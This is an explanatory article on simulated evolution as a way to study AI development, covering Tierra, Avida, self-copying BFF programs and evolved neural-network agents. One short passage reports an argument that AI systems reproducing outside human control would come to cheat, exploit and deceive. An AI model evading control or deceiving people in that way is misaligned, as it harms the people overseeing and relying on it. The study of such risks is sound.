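# Simulated Evolution of AI Systems as a Way to Study How AI Develops

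## How evolution runs on a computer

In simulated evolution, a computer keeps a population of systems, copies them with changes, and lets some variants leave more copies than others. The systems can be anything a computer can store and duplicate, such as a short program, the settings of a neural network, or the written instructions that steer a chatbot. After hundreds or thousands of rounds of copying, the population usually differs a good deal from the original, and researchers study what appeared, in what order, and why. People who work on AI are interested in this method because AI systems also come in versions, and developers carry only some of them forward.

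A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple connected units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, determine what the network does. A language model is a large neural network that can write text by computing which words are likely to come next. An LLM agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, with a memory and tools such as a code editor or a web browser, so that it can act on its surroundings. The code, prompts and tools around the model are called its scaffold.

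A simple round of evolution on a computer might start with 100 programs that sort lists of numbers. The computer times each program, makes five copies of each of the fastest twenty, changes a few instructions in the copies, deletes the original hundred and starts again. The program code is the heritable unit, meaning whatever passes from parent to offspring by copying. The changed instructions are variation, and the unequal copying is selection. A chain of programs linked by descent is a lineage. Fitness is the expected number of copies that a variant leaves in a given environment, so a program certain to be among the fastest twenty has a fitness of 5, and one certain not to be has a fitness of 0.

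Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012), in *Embodied artificial evolution*, describe this method as turning evolution from a theory that explained a past process into a tool for starting new ones. The experimenter controls every component and can use mechanisms that do not exist in nature, such as mixing the code of more than two parents.

### The conditions for evolution by natural selection

Not every loop of this kind evolves. The usual test goes back to the biologist Richard Lewontin, whose *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals differ, the differences lead to different rates of survival and reproduction, and parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that the last principle is too strict. If tall individuals leave more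 offspring and height is inherited, the population gets taller, even if height makes no difference to success a generation later. Lewontin's later wording avoids this problem by requiring variation, heredity (offspring resemble their parents in the trait) and differences in fitness. The resemblance can be weak, as long as parents and offspring are more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations.

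The principles do not specify what the individuals are made of or how inheritance works, so they can apply to software. They also do not require scarcity. Two bacterial strains in a surplus of broth undergo selection if one divides faster. Lewontin's best example outside organisms is a set of test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues let an enzyme copy RNA molecules with occasional mistakes. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present.

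On a computer, an experimenter can switch off each condition separately. If programs are copied without alterations, the population stops changing once the best of the original programs has taken over. If parents are chosen at random, the population still changes because some lineages die out by chance, but nothing favours faster programs. Biologists call this drift, and it makes change over time weak evidence of selection. If each copy is scrambled until it no longer resembles its parent, improvements don't carry over from one round to the next.

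Some cases don't fit the conditions well. Suppose a researcher deletes the worst half of a set of programs and copies none of the rest. The average improves, but nothing has reproduced. Godfrey-Smith considers such culling part of evolution by natural selection, but not enough for it. He also considers two types that each split into two offspring, one after a day and the other after two. Both produce the same number of offspring per individual, but the quick type multiplies by 2 each day and the slow type by about 1.41, so the quick type takes over. For programs that copy themselves, fitness therefore has to mean copies per unit of time.

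Researchers now dispute whether evolution by natural selection needs reproduction. In *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) simulated two types of unit that are produced by their surroundings rather than by parents. At intervals, the simulation wipes out every unit. Before then, units alter their surroundings in ways that make more of the same type likely later, and the type that does this better can become more common. In place of heredity, the model uses what Papale and colleagues call memory, a stability in the make-up of the whole population. The model is a fair challenge to the standard view, but they acknowledge that no new variants enter it, so it shows changes in the shares of two given types and no accumulation of new traits.

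### How fast a better variant spreads

Suppose a variant starts as 1% of the population and leaves 10% more copies per generation than the rest. If its share is p in one generation, its share in the next is 1.1p / (1.1p + 1 − p). After one generation, its share has risen only from 1% to 1.099%.

The calculation is easier using odds, meaning the variant's share of the population divided by everyone else's. The odds start at 1 to 99 and multiply by 1.1 each generation. They are even after n generations, where 1.1^n = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48.2. The variant first exceeds half the population at generation 49.

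| Generation | Share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 25 | 9.9% |
| 49 | 51.9% |
| 75 | 92.8% |
| 97 | 99.1% |

The variant's share follows an S-shaped curve, so an observer who checked at generation 10 would probably miss it. A variant that begins as one in a million needs 145 generations to pass half, only about three times as many as one that begins at 1%. The size of the advantage matters a great deal. If the variant makes 1% more copies instead of 10%, going from 1% to half takes 462 generations.

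The prediction can fail for two reasons. First, the calculation treats the advantage as fixed, but Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, stress that a fitness value applies to one environment, including the other organisms in it, and predicts only the short term. A variant that lives off its neighbours may lose its advantage as they become rare. Second, the variant can die out by chance. If it begins as a single copy in a large population, and the number of offspring varies randomly around a mean of 1.1 (following a Poisson distribution in the textbook model), its lineage dies out about 82% of the time.

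Spreading is only one round of selection. To build anything complicated, selection has to work on the results of earlier selection. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) shows how much faster this is with an old illustration by Richard Dawkins, a lock with 23 lettered wheels that opens on one phrase. At one random guess per second, the expected wait is about 10^25 years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the wait is about ten minutes. Unlike evolution, the lock has a known answer, and Arthur uses it only to compare speeds. The paper also shows that once correct wheels slip above a certain rate, the search becomes effectively random again.

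Arthur's lock undergoes cumulative selection by his broader definition, but it does not meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution because it has no population and makes no copies. A system can therefore improve steadily through trial and error without evolving by natural selection. Learning is the most familiar example in AI.

### Evolution, learning and design

Learning changes one system during its life, while evolution changes the make-up of a population. Engineers train most neural networks by gradient descent, in which the computer works out which small change to each weight would reduce the network's error, makes all those changes at once, and repeats. This process adjusts a single network, without competing networks or offspring. In neuroevolution, the computer instead makes many randomly altered copies of a network and keeps those that do best.

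Evolution and gradient descent can produce networks that are hard to tell apart. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) compared the average of many separate neuroevolution runs with a gradient-descent run on the same network, which had 7,489 weights. The averaged network was essentially the same as the one gradient descent produced, and the match improved as the mutations became smaller. To tell whether a network evolved or learned, one therefore has to know what the computer copied and on what basis, not just the finished weights.

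Simulated evolution can also include learning within each generation. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, trained every network and judged it by its performance after training. Offspring received the parent's weights from before training, with random noise added, so they inherited nothing the parent had learned. In a task of matching items to their attributes, evolved networks did no better than unevolved ones until they had some training. However, 4,000 generations of evolution cut the training needed from 1,597 passes through the data to 148. The networks and tasks were small, but the experiment separates the effects of evolution and learning unusually clearly.

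If the offspring had received the trained weights, inheritance would have been Lamarckian, meaning that parents pass on what they acquire in life. This is rare in biology but easy to implement on a computer. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare inheritance with and without this feature in a mathematical model. Each individual takes one of two actions, and only those whose action suits that generation's environment leave offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability p, a lineage grows fastest when a fraction p of its members take it. A lineage whose members all take the likelier action dies out the first time the other one succeeds. If a fraction f take the first action, the lineage's growth per generation is lower than the fastest possible by p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)). With p at 0.7 and f at 0.5, the difference is about 0.08, or 8%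 fewer descendants per generation.

When the environment changes, the old f may no longer be right. Under Darwinian inheritance each lineage keeps its f, so the population adapts only as a lineage with a better one spreads, which can take arbitrarily long if that lineage starts out rare. Lamarckian individuals adjust f by learning and pass on the adjustment, so adaptation does not depend on rare lineages. Lo and Zhao add what they call agent-directed evolution, in which individuals make several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution adapts fastest and Darwinian inheritance slowest. That condition limits the result, as does the simplicity of a model that reduces all behaviour to one number.

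Agent-directed evolution is close to design, in which someone foresees that a change will help and makes it. Godfrey-Smith allows evolution to include variation aimed at improvement, but notes that selection may then explain less of the outcome. *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* (2026) likewise treats AI as a source of structured variation that does not replace selection in a population. If an engineer gives an agent a memory and releases it, the memory is a product of design. If a language model writes fifty revisions of the agent's code and a test is used to choose which one to copy, the result depends on both the design of the variants and selection among them. Comparing the chosen revisions with randomly picked ones gives a rough estimate of how much selection contributed. If the random ones do nearly as well, selection contributed little.

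### New types and better-tuned copies

The calculations for a spreading variant describe how the shares of existing variants change, but not where a variant came from. Anyone studying how AI develops will also want to know when something new has appeared.

A workable way to distinguish a new type from a better-tuned copy is to compare its structure with its ancestor's. A tuned copy has the same kinds of parts, connected in the same way, but with different numbers in them. A new type has a kind of part, a connection, or a way of getting itself copied that its ancestor lacked and that changing the ancestor's numbers could not produce. For example, a robot's network is a tuned copy if only its weights change, even if the robot corners more smoothly as a result. It is a new type if it gains a feedback loop that lets it retain a trace of what it received a moment ago. Among LLM agents, rewording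 the prompt makes a tuned copy, while adding a second model to check the first model's work makes a new type.

This distinction is awkward in some cases. A network with fixed wiring that goes from bumping into walls to chasing prey through weight changes alone counts as a tuned copy. So does a language model with twice as many units of the same kind, even if it can do things that the smaller one cannot. Counting new behaviours instead would catch both cases, but behaviour comes in degrees, and the count depends on what the observer thinks to measure. It seems best to record new behaviour separately and to keep "new type" for new structure. The problem of open-endedness is whether a run can keep producing new types indefinitely.

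### What the simulations are for, and what does the selecting

Researchers run these simulations for three purposes, and a run that serves one may be useless for another. The oldest practical use is to generate new systems. Eiben and colleagues list satellite boom design among the cases where evolved solutions beat human experts or surprised researchers. For this purpose, the process doesn't need to resemble anything in the world as long as the product works.

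Others want to explain why a trait appears. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) reviews experiments on robots whose simple neural networks mutated at random. Within a few hundred generations, the robots evolved homing, predator and prey strategies, and altruism. These results show that selection on small random changes can produce such behaviours, but not whether animals evolved them in the same way.

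Forecasting is the most demanding use of a simulation. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) draws on biology and decades of digital experiments to argue that AI systems that reproduce outside human control would come to cheat, exploit and deceive. Such an argument depends on the selection in the experiments resembling the selection that real AI systems will face.

For this reason they distinguish "breeder" from "ecosystem" scenarios. In breeder scenarios, selection is imposed by an experimenter or developer, who uses a score to decide which variants to copy, as with the sorting programs. Selection in ecosystem scenarios is emergent, meaning that nobody sets a score and variants become common by getting hold of resources and copying themselves, as in Tierra, a world of self-copying programs. The two kinds of selection can mix. In Avida, a related system, programs copy themselves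 but earn extra processor time for tasks the experimenter has chosen.

Godfrey-Smith would not make much of the distinction between natural and artificial selection, since both meet the same conditions, and a 10% advantage spreads at the same rate under both. But different kinds of traits bring that advantage. A sorting program gains nothing from being good at copying itself, because the computer does the copying. Programs that must copy themselves benefit greatly from being good at it, and from being able to take memory from other programs. The person who wrote the sorting test can also rewrite it, which nobody can do when there is no test. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction useful but object that regulators cannot apply it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

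## Selection by a set score and selection by competition

A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself, mutates, and competes with other programs for processor time or memory, so nobody needs a rule for choosing which programs to copy. The ecologist Thomas Ray put this idea into practice in the early 1990s with Tierra. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, he argues that selecting programs this way makes evolution more creative, because self-copying programs can find ways of exploiting one another that no experimenter would have thought to reward.

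### How Tierra works

Ray ran Tierra's programs on a virtual computer, a machine simulated inside a real one, for two main reasons. Self-copying programs that evolved in the code of real computers might turn into viruses that are hard to eradicate. Also, almost any random change to ordinary machine code stops a program from working. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a language he designed to tolerate mutation. It has 32 instructions, each stored as five bits, so flipping any bit of an instruction produces another valid one.

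To keep the list that short, Ray left numbers out of the instructions. In most machine languages, an instruction to jump to another part of the program includes the destination's numerical address. In Tierra, a template follows the jump instruction instead. A template is a short pattern made from two instructions that do nothing, written here as 0 and 1. If the template is 0001, the computer searches in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, 1110, and continues from there. Ray borrowed the idea from proteins, which bind to each other where their shapes fit together.

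All the programs share one memory, the "soup", with room for 60,000 instructions. Each program can read and run code anywhere in the soup, but it can write only in its own block and in a second block that it reserves for its offspring. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) describes this limit on writing as a main improvement on Coreworld, an earlier system in which mutations produced many unstable programs.

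The programs take turns using the processor, each for a small slice of time. When the soup is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and those that make errors move up and are deleted sooner. One bit is flipped for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly 3% to 8% of copies of an 80-instruction program contain a copying error.

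Ray set no task or score in Tierra, but he wrote the rules for memory, time and death, and the reaper's penalty for errors is a mild form of imposed selection. A program's success still depends mostly on how fast it copies itself and which programs surround it.

### From parasites to cheats

Ray started each run with one program of 80 instructions, which he wrote by hand and called the ancestor. The ancestor finds the templates at its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves a block of that size. A copying routine then fills the block one instruction at a time, and the offspring splits off with its own virtual processor. The first copy takes 839 steps. After roughly 400,000 steps, about 375 programs fill the soup.

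Parasites typically appeared within the first few million steps, and a single flipped bit could produce one. The ancestor's copying routine begins with the template 1100, and the program ends with 1110. If a mutation changes the first template into the second, the program identifies the start of its copying routine as its own end, so it measures its length as 45 and copies only that much. The offspring has no copying routine and cannot reproduce alone. But when it calls the routine, the computer searches nearby memory and may find a neighbour's, which the parasite then runs to copy itself. The parasite is a new type by the earlier definition, because it has a way of getting copied that its ancestor lacked.

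A parasite does not directly harm the neighbour whose code it runs, but it is shorter than this host and competes with it for space. When hosts become scarce, the parasites' searches fail, the errors move them up the reaper's queue, and their numbers fall until the hosts recover. Ray found that these cycles could continue indefinitely.

Some programs of 79 instructions were resistant to parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out, while the same parasite coexisted with the ancestor. Occasionally a parasite of 51 instructions overcame the resistance. It was a direct descendant of the 45-instruction parasite, with seven instructions in place of one. Ray tested fourteen other parasites of the same length against the resistant hosts, and none could invade.

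Hyperparasites, which exploit parasites, were 80 instructions long, like the ancestor, but differed from it in 19 of them. When a parasite runs a hyperparasite's copying routine, the hyperparasite's code keeps control of the parasite's processor and replaces the location and length stored there with its own. From then on, that processor makes copies of the hyperparasite. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives.

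Programs of 61 instructions then took over. Each could copy itself only beside a similar program, because it needed its neighbour to pass control back. Sharing the work let them use shorter templates and be 24% smaller than the ancestor. Finally, cheats of 27 instructions settled between the cooperating programs and captured control as it passed from one to the other.

Nobody had specified any of these roles, and several were useful only because an earlier one existed. A hyperparasite's trick is useless without parasites, and a fixed score would have had to include a reward for it before parasites existed. Ray's design still mattered a great deal, because no program could have become a parasite if he had stopped programs from running each other's code.

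### Avida and the reward for logic

Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993, prevents this by giving each program its own memory, which by default other programs can neither read nor run. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* explains that a program reproduces by copying its instructions one by one into new memory, and that an error replaces the right instruction with a random one.

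Programs in Avida can also do more than copy themselves. They can take in binary numbers and combine them, and a program gets extra processor time if its output matches the result of a logic function on the experimenter's list. The simplest function, NOT, turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. The hardest of the usual nine, EQU, compares two numbers and marks the positions where they agree. The only logic instruction available is NAND, which gives 0 where both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1, so programs have to build the other functions from it. EQU takes at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program that performs it uses nearly 20 instructions.

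Adami told O'Neill (2003), in *Digital Evolution*, that these rewards were the most important difference from Tierra. He compared them to the energy that microbes get from chemical reactions. For a program, the rewards do work like that energy, but in Avida a researcher chooses which functions to reward and by how much. The biologist Francisco Ayala objected in the same article that people can get out of computers only what they put in. That is true of Avida's list of rewarded functions, but the researchers do not supply the code that performs them.

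The two kinds of selection combine in the rate at which a program copies itself. If a program needs c steps to copy itself and receives s steps per unit of time, it makes s/c copies per unit of time. Suppose a mutation adds a logic function and raises c from 800 to 1,000. The program then makes 20% fewer copies if the function earns no reward, but 60% more if the reward doubles its processor time. In general, a trait that multiplies processor time by b and copying work by k spreads when b is greater than k.

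The experimenter sets b, so this part of the selection is imposed. The value of k depends on how the program copies itself, and selection for a low k is emergent. Both kinds of selection act on the same program at once, so an Avida program can succeed by performing a rewarded function, copying itself more efficiently, or both.

### A trait that wins either way

The two kinds of selection are hardest to separate when a score rewards a trait that would have helped a program copy itself anyway. Program length in Tierra is a good test because Ray could vary how length affected processor time. He gave each program processor time per round in proportion to L^p, where L is the program's length. The work of copying a program is roughly proportional to its length, so the number of copies it makes per round is roughly proportional to L^p / L, or L^(p − 1).

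With p at 0, every program gets an equal slice of time, so a program of 40 instructions copies itself twice as often as one of 80. Short programs therefore win, even though nobody has rewarded shortness. With p at 1, the longer program gets enough extra time to make up for the extra work, so length alone brings no advantage. With p at 2, the longer program copies itself twice as often.

The length of the programs that evolved varied with this setting. Fortuna and colleagues write that the only pressure in Tierra was for rapid copying, which led to shorter and shorter programs. The University of Delaware's Messenger reported that the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. But in Ray's longest runs, with p at 1, programs stayed near 80 instructions for 178 million to 1.44 billion steps, and then programs of about 400 to 800 instructions replaced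 them within a million or two steps. When he favoured large programs, one run produced some longer than 23,000 instructions.

Suppose an experimenter sets p to −1, which amounts to a score for shortness. The score gives the 40-instruction program twice as much time as the 80-instruction one, and the shorter program also has half as much to copy, so it makes four times as many copies. If the experimenter drops the score and returns to equal slices, the shorter program still makes twice as many copies and still takes over. In Avida, by contrast, when the bonus for a logic function that slows copying is removed, programs without the function replace those that have it.

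To find out which kind of selection favours a trait, a researcher therefore has to remove the score and continue the run, because the trait itself and the speed at which it spreads are not enough to tell. This matters in practice because someone who sets a score can get rid of an otherwise disadvantageous trait by no longer rewarding it, but cannot get rid of shortness that way.

The two kinds of selection also produce different results at the extreme. If a computer copied whichever programs were shortest, the winner would be a single useless instruction. In Tierra, even the shortest program can reproduce only if it contains a copying routine or finds one nearby.

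### Hosts and parasites in Avida

Competition can also push programs towards abilities that a score does not favour. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) tested this by adding parasites to Avida. Each host had to perform at least one of the nine logic functions to obtain what it needed to reproduce, but it got nothing extra for performing harder ones. A parasite could infect a host only if it performed at least one of the same functions. It then used 80% of the host's processor time to copy itself.

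The experiment had 50 populations with parasites and 50 without. Each population had room for up to 14,400 hosts and began with one, which could perform only NOT. In the parasite runs, 400 parasites entered soon after the start. EQU evolved in 17 of the populations with parasites and in none of those without. In a 2003 Avida experiment, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but the researchers gave larger rewards for harder functions.

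In Avida, an infected host keeps a fifth of its processor time, so one that escapes infection has five times as much. That gain can outweigh a considerable increase in copying work, which helps to explain why a host would take on the harder work. But escape alone does not explain why hosts kept moving to harder functions, since they could have switched back and forth between two easy ones. In fact, the first new function was nearly always NAND, which is as simple as NOT.

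Zaman and colleagues explain this result by what they call the parasites' "memory" of earlier hosts. Most hosts performed one function at a time, but individual parasites often performed four or five, including ones that hosts had given up. A host that returned to an old function would meet parasites that could still infect it. Only functions that hosts had not yet used were safe, and as the simple ones ran out, the harder ones remained.

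To test the explanation, they ran a version without populations. They picked one mutant host that resisted the current parasite, then one mutant parasite that could infect that host, and repeated this for 50 rounds. This removed the mixture of hosts that had made it worthwhile for parasites to keep old functions. The hosts ended up no more complex than hosts that had evolved without parasites.

Two further experiments help show how a score differs from a competitor. In one, the mix of parasites stayed as it had been halfway through an earlier run, which resembles a fixed test. In the other, the mix changed only by repeating the changes recorded in an earlier run, which resembles a test that changes on a schedule. In both, the hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites could respond to them.

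The second comparison is weaker evidence than the first that the parasites' responses mattered, because the replayed parasites died out in 30 populations, compared with 12 in the original experiment. Some hosts may have stayed simpler because they had no parasites left to escape. The fixed parasites died out in only three of 49 populations.

Parasites also affected how easily their hosts could change. Zaman and colleagues tested every possible single-instruction change to the most common host in each population. Changes that swapped one function for another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. A host with such a genome has more ways to escape parasites with a single change, so its descendants are more likely to survive.

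Researchers still designed much of these experiments, including the nine functions and the rule for infection. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* notes that free-living programs in Avida cannot evolve into parasites, or parasites into free-living programs. The results therefore show only how parasites affect a population once they exist. The evidence that parasites can arise by themselves comes from Tierra.

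### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both start from a self-copying program that a person wrote. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) starts without one. Its main experiment fills a soup with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes in a minimal programming language called BFF. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which move two pointers, change or copy a byte, or mark the start and end of a loop.

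In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result as a single program, and splits it in two again. Code and data occupy the same string, so a program can rewrite both itself and its partner. There is no score, and no program enters or leaves the soup. A program that happens to contain a loop for copying its own bytes into its partner turns the partner into a second copy of itself. Until such a program appears, the soup has variation but little heredity. Selection can then begin, because programs pass on their code and some are copied more than others.

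Self-copying programs took over the soup in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected these takeovers by compressing the soup, since a soup full of copies compresses much better than random code.

Two controls tested whether self-copying programs had been there from the start by luck. In the first, three takeovers occurred in 1,000 runs of 128 epochs each. A self-copying program can easily fail because its partner may overwrite it first, so in the second control the researchers planted a working one in each soup. It took over within 128 epochs 22% of the time. If programs that arise by luck do equally well, three takeovers imply that about 14 of the 1,000 soups contained one at or near the start, which is far too few to explain the 40%.

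Random mutation was not necessary either, since takeovers were about as common with the mutation rate at zero. When the researchers also fixed the sequence of pairings in advance, about half the runs had a takeover. They concluded that self-copying programs arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and each other.

The choice of language made a large difference. In a version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and almost every run had a takeover within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, no takeover occurred in billions of executions. The shortest self-copying program the researchers could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes long in a modified version. The chance that 25 random bytes match one particular sequence is 1 in 2^200, or about 1 in 10^60, although other sequences might also work. When the researchers planted a self-copying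 program in a SUBLEQ soup, its copies often took over, so the language could support selection even though no such program arose there on its own.

Evolution could also continue after a takeover. In soups of programs written for the Z80, a real microprocessor, the first successful programs usually copied themselves by a roundabout method that used temporary storage. Programs that used the processor's built-in instructions for copying blocks of memory later replaced them, although no one had rewarded the better method.

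A follow-up by a team including two of the same researchers has weakened the claim about how self-copying programs arise. The 2024 experiments could detect a self-copying program only after it had spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested each program directly by running it beside random partners and checking whether most of its bytes survived five copies in a row. This let them count how many programs they tested before the first self-copying one appeared.

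| How the new programs arise | Average number tested before the first self-copying program |
|---|---|
| Programs rewrite each other in pairs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| As above, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

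Drawing purely random programs was about six times slower than letting programs interact, but drawing them from a better mix of bytes was faster. The same was true when Knierim and colleagues made small changes to existing programs instead of drawing new ones. When each byte had a 1% chance of changing, the best mix required about 990,000 programs, while the even mix required 440 million.

Interaction is therefore not an unusually powerful way to find self-copying programs, although the 2024 results had seemed to suggest that it was. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions that John Koza had already found such programs by random search in another language, Lisp. But the fastest searches in BFF had some help from people who knew what they were looking for. The value 64, for example, makes it easier to set the two pointers exactly one program length apart, so that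 each byte is copied to the matching place in the partner.

Self-copying programs still need interaction to spread. Under mutation alone, each program changes separately, so one that can copy itself has no other program to copy itself into. Knierim and colleagues also ran soups in which programs interacted but were blocked from building up long histories of copied and recombined code. Self-copying programs still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits, but they could no longer take over.

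## Neural-network agents evolved in simulated worlds

Besides self-copying programs, researchers evolve agents that live in a simulated landscape. Each agent has a body with a location, sensors that detect what is nearby, and a neural network that turns sensor readings into actions. At each time step, the network scores every possible action, such as eating or moving forward, and the agent takes one, usually with a high score.

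The heritable unit is the agent's genome. Depending on the experiment, it contains the network's weights, its wiring, the body plan, or some mix of these. Mutation can change only what the genome contains, and the experimenter fixes everything else.

In many of these worlds, energy determines which agents live and reproduce. Every action uses some energy, food restores it, and an agent that runs out soon dies. An agent that has gathered enough can produce an offspring, which starts with a share of its parent's energy. Agents that find food efficiently therefore tend to leave more offspring, so selection emerges without anyone scoring the agents.

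Reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, starts from a reward that the experimenter defines, such as +1 for reaching food and −1 for hitting a wall. Over many attempts, an algorithm adjusts a network's weights to make actions that led to reward more likely. In an energy world with fixed weights, no agent improves during its own life, and food matters only because it helps agents reproduce. An agent that ate constantly and never reproduced would do very well under a reward for eating, but it would leave no copies of itself.

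### Sims's creatures, Polyworld and JaxLife

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and brains of virtual creatures together. Each genome was a graph of nodes and connections that described both the creature's body parts and the neural circuits driving its muscles. Sims notes in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994) that variable-length genomes can take evolution beyond a space with a fixed number of dimensions, because a mutation can add a part as well as adjust one. The genome could also define a limb and its circuit once and then repeat them (Sims, 1994, *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition*).

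Sims's program imposed selection by scoring the creatures on swimming, walking, jumping or following. In some runs, shown in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, creatures instead competed for control of a green cube, so each creature's score depended on an opponent that had also evolved.

Selection was mostly emergent in Polyworld, which Larry Yaeger built at Apple. Its agents had seven built-in behaviours: moving, turning, eating, mating, attacking, changing their own brightness, and focusing their vision. The genome encoded both the body and the layout of the brain, and the brain could also learn during life. All actions and neural activity used energy. *An Artificial Life System and Computational Ecology* lists flocking, foraging and avoiding attack among the behaviours that emerged. *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures* (2011) describes a version that also controlled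 population size directly, adding newly created agents whenever the population fell below a minimum and capping it at 300.

*JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) added robots that agents could reprogram by sending them messages. The robots neither reproduced nor used energy. The agents had neural networks with memory and could make the land more or less fertile. In a run with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents created diagonal bands of fertile land and travelled along them. The robots moved along the same bands and helped raise the food yield, but the bands later collapsed.

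No meaningful patterns appeared with only 32 agents, but a population of 256 went through booms and crashes as it exhausted its main food source. Lu and colleagues also found that agents' actions usually became more sensitive to messages over time, which they call rudimentary communication. This is weak evidence of communication, since a message can influence an agent without conveying anything useful. They acknowledge that results vary greatly with the initial conditions.

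### Evolution without a reward at the Kempner Institute

A team led by Aaron Walsman at Harvard's Kempner Institute has since evolved populations of more than 60,000 agents. "There's no learning signal, so the only way an agent changes is through mutation," Walsman told John (2026) in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, the institute's account of the work. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, by Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), gives the details.

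They describe the set-up as an ecological game. A stochastic game, the usual mathematical model of several learners sharing a world, consists of agents, possible states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each agent. An ecological game leaves out the reward and adds a function that records which agents are alive and who their parents are.

The world is a square grid of land and water. Agents need water, energy and biomass, the material of their bodies. Each agent needs a fixed amount of biomass to exist, so a parent must gather a surplus to give to its offspring. The total amount of biomass never changes. Energy grows slowly on biomass lying on the ground and disappears when an agent uses it. Agents lose health as they age and when they run short of a critical resource. When an agent dies, everything it was carrying drops where it stood.

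An agent can rest, move forward, turn either way, eat any of the three resources, attack, or reproduce. In the main experiments, its network has two layers of 64 units, about 22,000 weights and no memory. Each offspring receives its parent's weights, each altered by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. Evolution can also change an agent's colour and how randomly it chooses among actions, but not its wiring or senses.

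The main experiment simulated a beach beside the sea. In one run on a 256 × 256 grid, agents could sense only their own condition and the resources in their cell. The agents that started on land soon died of thirst, while those in the water multiplied. Some of these wandered ashore, failed to find their way back, and died, so biomass moved steadily from sea to land. The sea could support fewer and fewer agents, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

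When Bejjani and colleagues added a compass, the population shrank in the same way at first. At around 150,000 steps, however, some agents began walking inland, eating the biomass left by the dead, and returning to the water. Within another 50,000 steps these "miners" had cleared the beach, and the population then lasted the full 2 million steps. The researchers counted mining as having emerged whenever the biomass on land fell by at least 10% from its peak. They ran four populations under each condition:

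| Grid | Starting agents | With compass: mined | With compass: died out | Without compass: mined | Without compass: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

A network without memory can probably mine without planning, by following a simple rule such as heading inland when carrying plenty of water and towards the sea when water runs low. The sea is always on the same side of the beach, so the weights can store which way to go. Results from other landscapes fit this explanation. On an island or an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always leads to water, all four populations with a compass took up mining. Three did so beside a channel and two beside a lake, where no such easy rule works.

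### What a larger world changes

In a further 192 runs, populations on 128 × 128 grids died out at about 25 times the rate of those on 512 × 512 grids. Mining arose at about six times the rate in the larger worlds, and at about 35 times the rate with a compass as without one. The estimate for world size contradicts a statement in the paper's main text that mining came sooner in smaller worlds. In the four-run experiments, populations that took up mining began after about 58,000 steps on average at both sizes, so the sizes probably differed mainly in how many populations took it up.

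Bejjani and colleagues also tested whether a large world behaves like the average of many small ones, and it did not. They compared four runs at 512 × 512, sixteen at 256 × 256 and sixty-four at 128 × 128, so each set had the same total area and the same total number of starting agents. When agents had a compass, mining appeared in all four of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones, but unreliably in the smallest.

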